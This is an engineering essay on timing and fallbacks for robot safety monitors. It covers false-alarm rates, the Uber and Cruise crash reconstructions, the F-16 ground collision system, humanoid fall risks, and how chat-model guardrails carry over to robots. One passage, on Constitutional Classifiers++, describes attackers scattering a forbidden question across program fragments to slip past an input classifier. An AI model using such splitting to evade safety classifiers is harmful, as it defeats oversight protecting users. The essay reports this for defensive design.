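At 1.2 s, each reach has a 2% chance of ending in a scald, which is as bad as 100 pauses. The expected harm, p × H, is therefore 2 pauses, more than the harm of one pause, so the simple rule would interrupt every pour. Waiting another half second gives nearly twice the net benefit. If a scald is ten times as bad, interrupting everybody early is slightly better, because missing even one dangerous reach in twenty is worse than 90 extra pauses.

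Waiting helps only if the robot can estimate accurately how long it can wait. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 0.75 s, so a robot that aimed to start righting the kettle 0.7 s before the hand arrived could start too late. A robot with less accurate timing has to act earlier, so it interrupts more harmless reaches.

### How false alarms add up

A monitor in the control loop decides many times a second whether to intervene. At 20 checks a second, it makes 72,000 checks an hour. If 1 check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, that is about seven false alarms an hour, or one every eight minutes. Reducing this to one false alarm in a ten-hour day would require a rate of 1 in 720,000.

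This slightly overstates the problem, because false alarms come in bursts. A monitor that mistakes a tea towel for a hand will probably do so again 50 ms later. Suppose that half of all false alarms repeat on the next check. The 7.2 false alarms an hour then form 3.6 bursts. If the robot reacts only after five alarms in a row, it ignores all but one burst in 16 and stops needlessly about once every four and a half hours. Waiting for the fifth alarm adds 0.2 s of delay, during which a hand moving at 1 m/s covers 20 cm. The robot would also miss some dangers, because a real hand does not set off every check.

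Slow judges have a similar problem even though they answer rarely, because real danger is rare. The VLM judge in HazardArena caught 77% of unsafe requests and refused 10% of safe ones. If one household request in 1,000 is dangerous, the judge would correctly refuse about 8 out of 10,000 requests and needlessly refuse 999, or about 130 needless refusals for every justified one.

By the rule above, even this judge is worth having if the average injury is worse than about 130 needless refusals, and many injuries are. But the rule assumes that each interruption does a fixed amount of harm, independent of the others. In practice, people get tired of interruptions and switch the safeguard off, losing its protection against real dangers. If the safeguard is expected to prevent injuries that are together as bad as 1,000 pauses over its life, a false alarm that raises the chance of the owner disabling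 it by 0.1 percentage points does twice the harm of the pause alone, because the expected loss of protection is as bad as a second pause.

Engineers of cars and aircraft have faced the same trade-off for longer than robot developers have.

### The suppressed second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crossing. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's logs.

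| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | unknown object | standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
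| 1.5 | 44 mph | unknown object | partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | bicycle | fully in the car's path; emergency |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | bicycle | sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected her from the start, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

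Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it suppressed any braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it feared false alarms, in which the car would make a violent manoeuvre for nothing. The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard without cause is more likely to be hit from behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though those crashes may have had nothing to do with false alarms.

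If the hazard was still there after a second, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently. The designers had ruled out hard braking that would only make a collision less severe.

#### What braking could have done

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of what difference the second made. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and doing 19 m/s. Braking steadily at 7 m/s², it would have needed almost 27 m to stop, so it would still have hit her, but at about 8 m/s (18 mph) instead of 39 mph. People are far more likely to survive an impact at the lower speed.

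That assumes the brakes reach full force at once. Under the designers' jerk limit of 5 m/s³, full braking takes 1.4 s to build up, and the car would have hit her at about 35 mph even without the one-second suppression. To stop in time within both limits, it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact, when the software was predicting that she would ride along the next lane. So the suppression did not by itself cause the collision, because the car had already missed its last safe moment and the software had not detected this.

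Much gentler braking would have been enough earlier. At 3.9 s before impact the car was 74 m away and could have stopped by slowing at less than 3 m/s², about as hard as a driver might brake for a yellow light. By then the software had detected something near the road and had changed its classification twice. That was a decent reason to brake gently, though a poor one for an emergency stop. C in the formula is small for gentle braking and large for an emergency stop, so a much lower p is enough to justify braking gently. The software had no option to do this for an object that it didn't predict would enter the car's path.

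The rule against braking when braking could only make a crash less severe is harder to defend. At 0.2 s before impact, p was practically 1, so a false alarm was very unlikely. The rule gave no weight to making an injury less severe. The NTSB found that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber has since changed it so that the car brakes as hard as its limits allow in these cases too. Uber also changed the tracking software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

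#### The operator as the backup

The operator was supposed to step in during the second when the car suppressed braking, but it gave her no signal when that second began and alerted her only 0.2 s before impact. Even a signal at the start would probably have come too late for her to brake within that second, since surprised drivers take about 1.5 s to react, according to Green's review. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, and she braked 0.7 s after the impact.

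The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. They also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. Such an operator could have watched the woman cross for several seconds and would not have needed the car's alert.

The car also had Volvo's emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The braking system might have reduced the speed of the impact or prevented it. The NTSB considered turning it off without fully replacing it the loss of a layer of safety. Uber later made it available again during self-driving.

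### A safeguard that waits for the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. The US Air Force first tried warnings, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it put six warning systems in the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots who could respond often ignored the systems or turned them off because the warnings came too early.

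Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that a system relying on the pilot has to warn early enough for the pilot to react and pull up. At that point, a pilot flying low on purpose is not yet in danger. Their answer, Auto GCAS, does not have to allow for the pilot's reaction time, so it takes control only once the pilot could no longer avoid the crash. It then pulls the aircraft up and gives control back.

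The designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the mission, and third to prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might endanger the aircraft or get in the pilot's way, the system stays inactive. The six ignored warning systems explain why preventing collisions comes last.

In operation it repeats the following steps.

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, which means rolling until the wings are level and then pulling up at five times the force of gravity. The prediction includes the delay before the recovery takes effect.
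2. It reads the ground ahead from a digital map, divides the area into strips across the flight path, and keeps the highest point in each strip. This gives a side view of the terrain.
3. It lays the predicted path over that side view.
4. If the path touches the terrain at any point, the flight controls carry out the recovery.

This is a safety filter with one prepared manoeuvre. It predicts the outcome of that manoeuvre, not of the pilot's current course, so it can calculate how long it can safely wait before intervening.

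#### Measuring what counts as a nuisance

To decide how late the system should intervene, the developers needed to know what pilots would regard as an interruption. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how they tested this. Pilots flew towards the ground in different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

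The "nuisance budget" is the time between that limit and the last moment at which the strongest recovery would still clear the ground. A recovery that starts within it is late enough not to annoy the pilot and early enough to work. Pilots also wanted the recovery to be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's capability. A gentle recovery has to start earlier, when the pilot still has the situation under control.

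The developers measured the budget in seconds, while earlier efforts used height above the ground. A jet 300 m up has six seconds left if it is descending at 50 m/s but only a second and a half at 200 m/s, so no single height suits both. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* reports that the test flights used the same measure. The crews simulated every run first and began with a margin of at least four seconds. For runs that copied real accidents, they worked down to three, two and finally one and a half seconds, and stopped as soon as they felt uncomfortable.

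Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours, and quotes a crew member who saw dust rising from the desert floor on a low pass during which the system did not intervene. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated, so the counts may simply have been made at different times. They come from the organisations that built the system, and some of these pilots might have recovered by themselves. One case is harder to doubt because a student pilot had lost consciousness and the aircraft had started to roll level and pull up before he came round.

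Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most for their trust in the system. The sample is small and test pilots are an unusual group, but their opinion matters because they could switch the system off. The pilots liked two arrows on the display that move closer together as a recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots may fly more aggressively because the arrows show exactly how much room is left. Similarly, someone who has learnt that their robot always stops pouring in time may stop moving their hand out of the way.

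Engineers at Uber and the Air Force both gave avoiding false alarms priority over preventing collisions. The aircraft system acts at the last moment when it can still prevent a collision, using nearly all of the aircraft's maneuvering ability. Uber's car spent another second confirming the hazard after that moment had passed, then slowed gently.

#### The same idea in a small aircraft

A threshold that suits one kind of flying may be wrong for another. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a version of the system that NASA designed for small aircraft, using the Cessna 172, a common four-seat trainer. This version prevented 98.5% of crashes in more than 60,000 simulated emergencies.

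Hook and colleagues then used records of more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours, to work out when the system would have stepped in. It would have done so needlessly in over 30% of flights, or roughly one affected flight for every 75 minutes in the air. That is far less frequent than the seven false alarms an hour in the kettle example, but they still call the system "quite nuisance-prone". The real figure may be lower, because they estimated each aircraft's attitude from position reports, and at least one false activation came from a wrong altitude in the data.

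Most of the needless activations came near airports, during take-off, landing and training. Flying low towards the ground is an emergency during most of a fighter's mission, but every landing requires it. The system already suppresses its response near runways, but this suppression sometimes failed. Widening the zones where it does this would reduce false alarms but leave the aircraft unprotected in more places, including some where small aircraft crash.

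### A nuisance budget for the kettle

A designer could measure a nuisance budget for pouring in much the same way, by having people pour cold water into a mug while a hand or a dummy hand approaches and recording when they stop. Suppose they stop when the hand is about a second from the stream. A robot with a latency of 0.05 s must detect the hand 0.55 s ahead, which leaves a budget of about 0.45 s in which stopping would still work and would not seem fussy.

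With a latency of 2 s, the robot would have to decide 2.5 s ahead, which is 1.5 s before a person would think of stopping. Its time budget is negative, so every successful stop would look like a false alarm to the person holding the mug. Faster detection therefore reduces false alarms as well as injuries.

The kettle is still harder than the aircraft because a hand can speed up, turn or pull back, while the ground stays where it is mapped. Even a fast robot therefore needs a margin for what the hand might do, and that margin comes out of the 0.45 s. If a hand half a metre away speeds up from 1 m/s to 2 m/s, it arrives a quarter of a second sooner, which uses up more than half of that time.

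## Whether stopping is a safe response

A robot that detects the hand in time still has to respond. A chatbot can nearly always refuse, and refusing usually leaves the user no worse off. The nearest equivalent for a robot is to stop, but stopping can do harm because water keeps running and oil keeps heating after the motors stop.

### How long a stop stays safe

One way to sort the cases is by how long a robot can stay stopped before something goes wrong. If that time is longer than a person or a slow model needs to decide what to do next, the robot can stop and wait. Otherwise it needs a different fallback. The table gives rough estimates of this time for a hold, in which the motors stay powered.

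| Situation | What happens during a hold | How long the hold stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm in free space | nothing | indefinitely |
| Drone in the air | it hovers | minutes, until the battery runs low |
| Arm holding a frying pan on a flame | the oil heats up | a few minutes |
| Car in traffic | other drivers must brake or swerve | seconds on a fast road |
| Kettle pouring into a half-full mug | the mug overflows | about 3 s, or no time at all if a hand is underneath |
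| Two-legged robot in mid-step | it tips over | about a second |
| Arm pressing a person against a worktop | it keeps pressing | no time at all |

Suppose the burner puts 750 W into the frying pan and its oil, which together need 900 J to warm by 1 °C. The temperature then rises by about 0.8 °C a second. Oil at a frying temperature of 180 °C would take about three and a half minutes to reach 350 °C, close to the point where it can catch fire without a spark. That is plenty of time for a judge that takes three seconds, or an owner who hears an alarm, to tell the robot to turn off the burner. If nobody answers, the robot has to act by itself.

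Cutting a robot's power can cause harm or prolong it. A hovering drone falls. An arm that has trapped somebody locks its brakes and keeps them trapped. To free the person, the arm has to back away, or its motors have to go slack enough for the person to push it off. But a slack arm may sag onto them under its own weight.

A car can do harm by braking. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) is a recall notice for 1,194 driving systems made by the robotaxi company Cruise. The cars could brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist came up behind them, which raised the risk of a crash.

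### Why a two-legged robot falls

A table stands without power because its weight acts inside the area between its legs. A two-legged robot has a much smaller area under its feet, and while it walks, its weight often acts outside that area. Its motors keep it upright by correcting its balance many times a second.

The speed of a fall follows from treating the robot as a stick that pivots at the ankle, with its mass at height l. If the ankle goes slack, gravity tips the stick faster the further it leans. Starting from rest at a small lean θ₀, the lean after t seconds is approximately

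θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/l))

With l = 1 m and a starting lean of 2°, the robot leans 5° after half a second and 23° after one second. A real robot's knees would also buckle, so it would drop sooner. If a 60 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 J, roughly 16 times its kinetic energy when walking at 1 m/s. Cutting the power can therefore be more dangerous for anyone standing next to the robot than letting it walk.

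According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company first relied on a remote emergency stop in early deployments of its humanoid robot, Digit. It then added an external safety controller, but Digit fell whenever communication with that controller failed. Agility then put a safety computer on the robot itself and added a controlled, category 1 stop. The motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

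A robot that comes to a controlled stop while standing still needs power to stay upright, so it will fall if the power is cut. Kneeling is better because it lowers the robot's centre of mass and spreads its weight over knees and feet, so the robot can presumably stay in place without power. Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, watches for people and responds by moving out of their way, stopping or sitting down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer says the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. The public evidence comes from the company itself, and a staged video can't show how often the robot kneels in time.

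Kneeling also takes longer than halting an arm. If a robot takes 0.1 s to detect a person and 2 s to kneel, someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers about 3.4 m in that time. The robot therefore has to detect them at least that far away to finish kneeling before they reach it.

#### The draft standard for balancing robots

Existing standards leave out mobile factory robots that balance actively. BSI lists the gaps in its description of the proposed standard ISO 25785-1. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't address factories. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, Agility proposed the new standard. The company is also helping to write it.

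The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It had reached the working-draft stage by June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, and ISO has since listed it as a committee draft under review. It still has to pass at least one vote by national standards bodies. A separate second part on complete installations is planned. DIN also lists a planned European version, and work on it began in January 2026.

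Once finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces closed to the public, and it will not cover household robots or dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. Until now Agility has kept its humanoids behind physical barriers wherever their movement or balance could endanger workers. Digit 5 is the first humanoid the company intends to run without barriers, at a safe distance from people, and it is going ahead before the standard is finished.

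### The robotaxi that stopped and then moved

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with California's utilities regulator, together with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with officials. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two reports.

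| Seconds from impact | Car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | a woman enters the crosswalk ahead against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | she leaves the car's lane and then pauses in the next one |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | a Nissan with a human driver hits her in that lane |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | she lands in the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | the car begins to brake and steer right |
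| 0 | 18.6 mph | the car hits her |
| 0.23 | – | its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | the car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | – | it starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | – | a front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 | – | the software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | the car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

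The first impact was hard to avoid. To avoid it, the car had to command the brakes by the moment she landed, but it did so half a second later. Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical, because the car had sped up while she was crossing its lane and had tracked her until the Nissan struck her.

The second movement was avoidable. After a collision, Cruise's software chose from a set of prepared responses, and in this case it went wrong.

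1. The choice depended on what the car had hit, on which side, and how severe the impact seemed.
2. To find the side, the software looked up where it had last tracked the struck object. The woman was lying too close to the car for its laser sensors to detect more than a raised leg, so the software recorded a side impact.
3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The side impact triggered a less severe response, which was to stop in the outermost lane.
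4. The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software went looking for a better spot.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them. The car stopped early only because another monitor detected the wheel mismatch. Without that monitor, Koopman writes, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

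That monitor used another prepared list, with five "degraded states" ranked by how well the car could still drive. For a minor fault, the car would finish its shift. For more serious ones, it would pull over, slow gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, or stop quickly in its lane. None of these responses depended on whether a person was touching the car.

No one could have intervened between the car stopping and pulling over, because it moved again after a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds and found it already pulling over. When emergency workers arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was while they freed the woman.

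#### What went wrong with the fallback

Pulling over is a sensible default, because a car stopped in its lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may also have made Cruise keen to clear the road. But after this collision the car could have stayed where it was for 30 seconds with little harm. Suppose that dragging somebody is as bad as blocking a lane for a year. By the rule that an interruption is worthwhile when p exceeds C/H, waiting 30 seconds for a remote operator is worthwhile if the chance that somebody is under the car exceeds about one in a million. The chance is far higher than that after the car hits something that isn't a vehicle.

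The collision had also made the car's picture of its surroundings much worse, and the car needed that picture to choose its response. Fallbacks that depend on the scene generally have this weakness, because a robot usually needs one when something unexpected has happened and its sensors or model may be wrong. A fallback fixed in advance can still be sound if the robot checks, before and during the manoeuvre, that the conditions for it hold. Cruise's software acted on one wrong conclusion and did not revise it when the wheel began to spin.

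The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, and that the risk need not be minimal. He thinks that after a collision the car should wait briefly for remote help, and should not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driving systems. The company said that with its new software the car would have stayed where it was instead of pulling over. California had already suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The recall for unexpected braking came nine months after the recall for pulling over, so Cruise's software had both moved a car when it should have stayed still and braked when it should have kept going. NHTSA's *ODI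 Resume* (2025), which closed the federal safety regulator's investigation, notes that Cruise had ceased operations.

### Responses between carrying on and stopping

A robot arm has options besides moving at full speed and stopping. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that chooses among these options without retraining the vision-language-action model (VLA). It compares the camera images with the arm's measured position and the VLA's commands. For example, if the arm has moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably old.

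Depending on the size and type of mismatch, the system can

- carry out the action chunk as it is;
- slow down by scaling the movements;
- carry out only the first few commands and then ask the VLA for a new chunk;
- hold, with no motion and the gripper keeping its last command.

In serious cases it may first make one small movement in reverse and then hold. Two components set the limits separately. A monitor looks at the images and the arm, and a verifier looks at the proposed chunk. With scales λ₁ and λ₂ and lengths h₁ and h₂, the arm carries out

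motion = λ₁ × λ₂ × commanded motion, for min(h₁, h₂) commands

If the monitor allows 60% of the commanded motion for eight commands and the verifier allows 50% for four, the arm makes 30% of the commanded motion for four commands.

Yu and colleagues tested this with π₀ on 40 simulated tabletop tasks, with 2,000 runs for each method in each condition. They made the robot's movements drift, fed it camera images three frames old, or covered part of the image with a checker pattern. They compared their system with three fixed rules. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot completed its task.

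| Method | Undisturbed | Covered image | Old images | Drifting movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 93.0 | 49.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 |
| ActFovea | 93.8 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 90.1 |
| Hold whenever images look old or repeated | 93.1 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 84.9 |
| Always use short chunks | 91.7 | 32.4 | 70.7 | 89.9 |
| Always limit and smooth the motion | 82.2 | 30.9 | 70.2 | 70.4 |

No fixed rule worked in every case. Short chunks did almost as well as ActFovea against drift but were worse than no safeguard when the images were old. Under the hold rule, the robot never completed a task with old images. The images stayed old, so the arm never moved again.

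The large gain with the covered image comes mostly from ActFovea's reconstruction of the hidden part of the picture rather than from its graded responses. Without the repaired images, success fell to 16.0%. The graded responses also depend on diagnosing the disturbance correctly. Without that diagnosis, success with old images fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, and success with the covered image fell to 41.7%, which is lower than with no safeguard. Cruise's software also depended on a correct diagnosis, and a wrong one sent the car forward.

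In a fourth test, the camera feed froze for good and the system could only give up safely. ActFovea did so in all 2,000 runs, making an average of two small movements after it detected the problem. Without the hold and the rest of the safe-failure procedure, the robot made about 259 more movements. The simpler hold rule scored zero on the same test, partly because of how Yu and colleagues define safe failure. It held still at 96.55% of its decisions but never reached the final state they count as safe. In a kitchen, an arm that behaved this way would still be much less dangerous than one with no safeguard.

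The test includes no people or hot liquids, and completing a task isn't the same as avoiding harm. If a person is near an arm whose images are always three frames old, the hold rule's 0% might be the better result. Yu and colleagues state that the system does not guarantee that the arm will avoid collisions.

### A plain stop or a recovery suited to the situation

Engineers can measure a plain stop in advance and build it from parts with known failure rates. It does not depend on the camera or the model, so it still works when the camera is blocked or the model has misread the scene. A fallback that moves the robot can make it hit something, so it needs safeguards of its own.

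Supporters of recovery actions reply that a stop can be simple and testable and still harm people. A fighter jet can't stop in flight, so the Air Force's system pulls up instead. Stopping can also make a safeguard look better than it is. The simulated car's flag-and-stop guardrail, for example, had the fewest failures because it ended the run.

A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Let q be the share of interventions in which stopping is the wrong response, and e the share in which a system that chooses between responses picks the wrong one. If both mistakes are equally bad, choosing is better only when

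e < q

For a fixed arm working in free space, holding still is rarely the wrong response, so q is close to zero and even a good system for choosing between responses would probably add more mistakes than it removes. The same applies to a car that has just hit a pedestrian and stopped. For a robot pouring from a kettle, q is close to one because the water keeps running if the robot holds still. Always tilting the kettle back works better than either holding still or using an elaborate system to choose a response.

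This suggests choosing the fallback based on what the robot can measure about itself. Joint sensors can detect whether the kettle is tilted or a foot is in the air, and they don't depend on the camera or on recognising a person. The designer can prepare one response for each phase of a task, such as righting the kettle before holding still or finishing the step before kneeling, and test each one like an ordinary stop. After the first response, the robot should move again only with new evidence that the movement is safe, or with a person's approval if holding still leaves enough time to ask.

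Preparing responses in advance is harder when two hazards call for opposite movements. Suppose a humanoid is carrying a kettle of boiling water when a child runs up to it. If the robot kneels, it can't fall on the child, but it brings the water down to the child's height. If it remains standing, the water stays higher, but the robot could fall if its power fails. A designer would have to choose between these risks before the robot picks up a kettle. The draft of ISO 25785-1 won't help with that choice, because it covers neither homes nor dangerous loads.

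## Which safeguards built for text still work on a robot

A prepared response, such as righting the kettle, is only useful if something triggers it in time. Many robot developers already have possible triggers, because the language model that plans the robot's work comes with safeguards its maker built for chat. Whether one of these safeguards still works on a robot depends on how long it takes, whether it needs a finished output to inspect, and whether it assumes that a bad output has had no effect yet or that somebody can repair the effect later.

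| Text safeguard | Time it takes | Needs a finished output? | Relies on undoing? | Nearest counterpart on a robot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | none added | no | no | VLA trained to turn back from unsafe instructions | usable in altered form |
| Classifier on the request | about 20–90 ms, or seconds for a large judge | no | no | the same classifier on the user's instruction | usable as it is |
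| Check on the whole reply before release | the full writing time plus the check | yes | yes, the operator must be able to discard the reply | check on the plan | usable only before motion |
| Classifier that reads the reply as the model writes it | about 2–10 ms per check | no | partly, since the user may have read the beginning | safety filter on each command | usable in altered form |
| Writing the reply again | the time to write another reply | yes | yes | new action chunk in place of a rejected one | usable only before the chunk runs |
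| Monitoring written reasoning | a second or more, mostly for the writing | no, but the reasoning must come first | no | monitoring the planner's reasoning | usable only before motion |
| Human approval | seconds to hours | yes | no | approval of a plan or of the next phase | usable only before motion, or during a safe hold |
| Review after the event, with bans and patches | hours to months | yes | yes | incident review, recall and software update | usable for the next person, not for the one already hurt |

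### Refusals and checks on the request

Refusal training adds no delay, because the refusal is the model's own output. But a robot has to refuse with a motion or a safe stop instead of a sentence, so developers have to teach refusal again with examples of an arm turning back. This has worked on a real arm for hazards like those in the training data.

A classifier that checks the request needs the fewest changes to work on a robot, because the user still gives the instruction in words and the robot hasn't started moving. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard model that reads the prompt and answers with a single token (a word or part of a word), either "allow" or "block". Half of its calls finished within 19 to 25 ms, depending on the load, and nine in ten within about 60 ms, not counting network time. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026)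 reports that guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters take 50 to 90 ms. It also reports that a probe, a tiny classifier that reads numbers the main model has already computed, adds only about 4 ms.

General-purpose models used as judges take much longer. Those in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) took 1.5 to 5.9 seconds per prompt, and the slowest was not the most accurate. A six-second delay before the robot moves is only a nuisance.

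These delays would matter if a developer reused a request classifier during motion. A robot that issues 50 commands a second has 20 ms for each, and most of these classifiers take longer. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), one version of a prompt classifier took 53 ms on average, but about 326 ms or more for one request in a hundred. A user waiting for tea would not notice a delay that long, but a robot that called the classifier twice a second while pouring would face one about every 50 seconds.

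A request classifier can also miss a danger that the user spreads over several harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and had the model put it back together. The input classifier received only fragments, so Anthropic built a classifier that reads the reply together with the request.

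Requests to a robot can be harmless separately but dangerous together, even when nobody intends harm. For example, someone might ask a robot to pour bleach into a bucket and, ten minutes later, to add descaler, which can release toxic gas when mixed with bleach. A check on the second request will miss the danger unless it has a record of what the robot has already done. The last good time to refuse is at that second request, when the user can still empty the bucket.

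### A finished reply and a finished plan

The simplest check on a chatbot's output waits until the reply is complete. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for what this costs. Let N be the number of tokens in the reply, v the number the model writes per second, M the number of sentences and D the time for one check. The total time is

- N/v + D if one check runs after the whole reply;
- N/v + M × D if the model stops writing during a check on each sentence;
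- N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D if the model keeps writing during the checks, where Δ is the part of a check that outlasts the writing of a sentence.

Replies in the test averaged 160 tokens in 16 short sentences, and each check took 36 ms. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the model takes 3.2 s to write a reply. A single check at the end brings the total to 3.24 s, and pausing to check each sentence brings it to 3.78 s. Checking in parallel with writing also takes 3.24 s in total, because each sentence takes 0.2 s to write and the previous sentence's check finishes well within that time (Δ = 0). It also lets the user read the first sentence after about a quarter of a second instead of waiting for the whole reply.

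A robot's plan is the closest equivalent to a finished text reply, and RoboGuard already checks plans the way a text safeguard checks replies. The full motion can't be checked in advance because the robot computes most of its commands only after it starts moving. The largest piece of motion that exists in advance is an action chunk, which usually lasts about a second.

A check on a chunk of robot actions can run in parallel, like a check on a sentence of text. If a chunk lasts one second, and computing and checking the next one takes half a second, the arm never has to pause. But the next chunk is then based on a camera image that is older by the time the check takes.

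An e-mail that passes a check at noon can usually still be sent safely at one o'clock, but a robot's plan can also become dangerous while it waits. A plan to pour tea might pass while nobody is near the mug and be dangerous ten seconds later because someone has reached for it. Approval of a robot's plan therefore needs an expiry time, or a list of conditions that the robot tests again just before each step.

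### Reading the reply as the model writes it

Chat services usually show text while the model is still writing it. *PGuard* (Alibaba, 2026) points out that a check after the last word cannot protect a user who has already read the reply. Newer guards therefore check each token, or every few tokens, and can stop the reply partway through.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which used one classifier on the request and another on the growing reply. Together they increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 2026 version runs a probe on everything and calls a larger classifier only when the probe finds something suspicious, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that it adds 3.5% as much computing as their previous system did and refuses 0.05% of requests in real use. Both papers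 report extra computing rather than the delay in milliseconds. Like the probe, PGuard reads the main model's internal numbers, and its developers found that it increased total time by 0.82 to 2.26% on a model with 122 billion parameters.

In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), guard models called StreamGuard took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision on a data-centre chip, while the chat models they monitored took 9.8 or 99.2 ms per token. The paper divides the guard's time by the time between tokens. All of StreamGuard's ratios were below 1, which means the verdict arrives before the next token goes out. At a ratio of 1 or more, the number of additional tokens that reach the user is roughly the ratio, rounded up, minus one.

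The same formula applies to motor commands. At 50 commands a second, a check that takes 184 ms has a ratio of 9.2, so nine more commands would reach the motors before it finished. A judge that takes three seconds would let 149 through, or about three seconds of motion. StreamGuard would be fast enough for a control loop, at least on that chip, but it is a text classifier and can't process motor commands.

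Stopping early also prevents more harm with text than with a robot. When PGuard's developers replayed the unsafe replies it had detected, they found that it had flagged 86.3% of them within the first tenth of the reply. Somebody who has read a tenth of a recipe for a poison has probably learned little, but if a robot pours hot water from a kettle onto someone, the first tenth can already scald them.

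*Predict, Don't React* applies the same tolerance in its scoring, counting a stop as on time if it comes before the end of the unsafe sentence. By that standard, the largest StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of unsafe replies on time, stopped 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. Under the same scoring, a robot would count as stopping a pour on time if it stopped before the mug was full, even if a hand was underneath.

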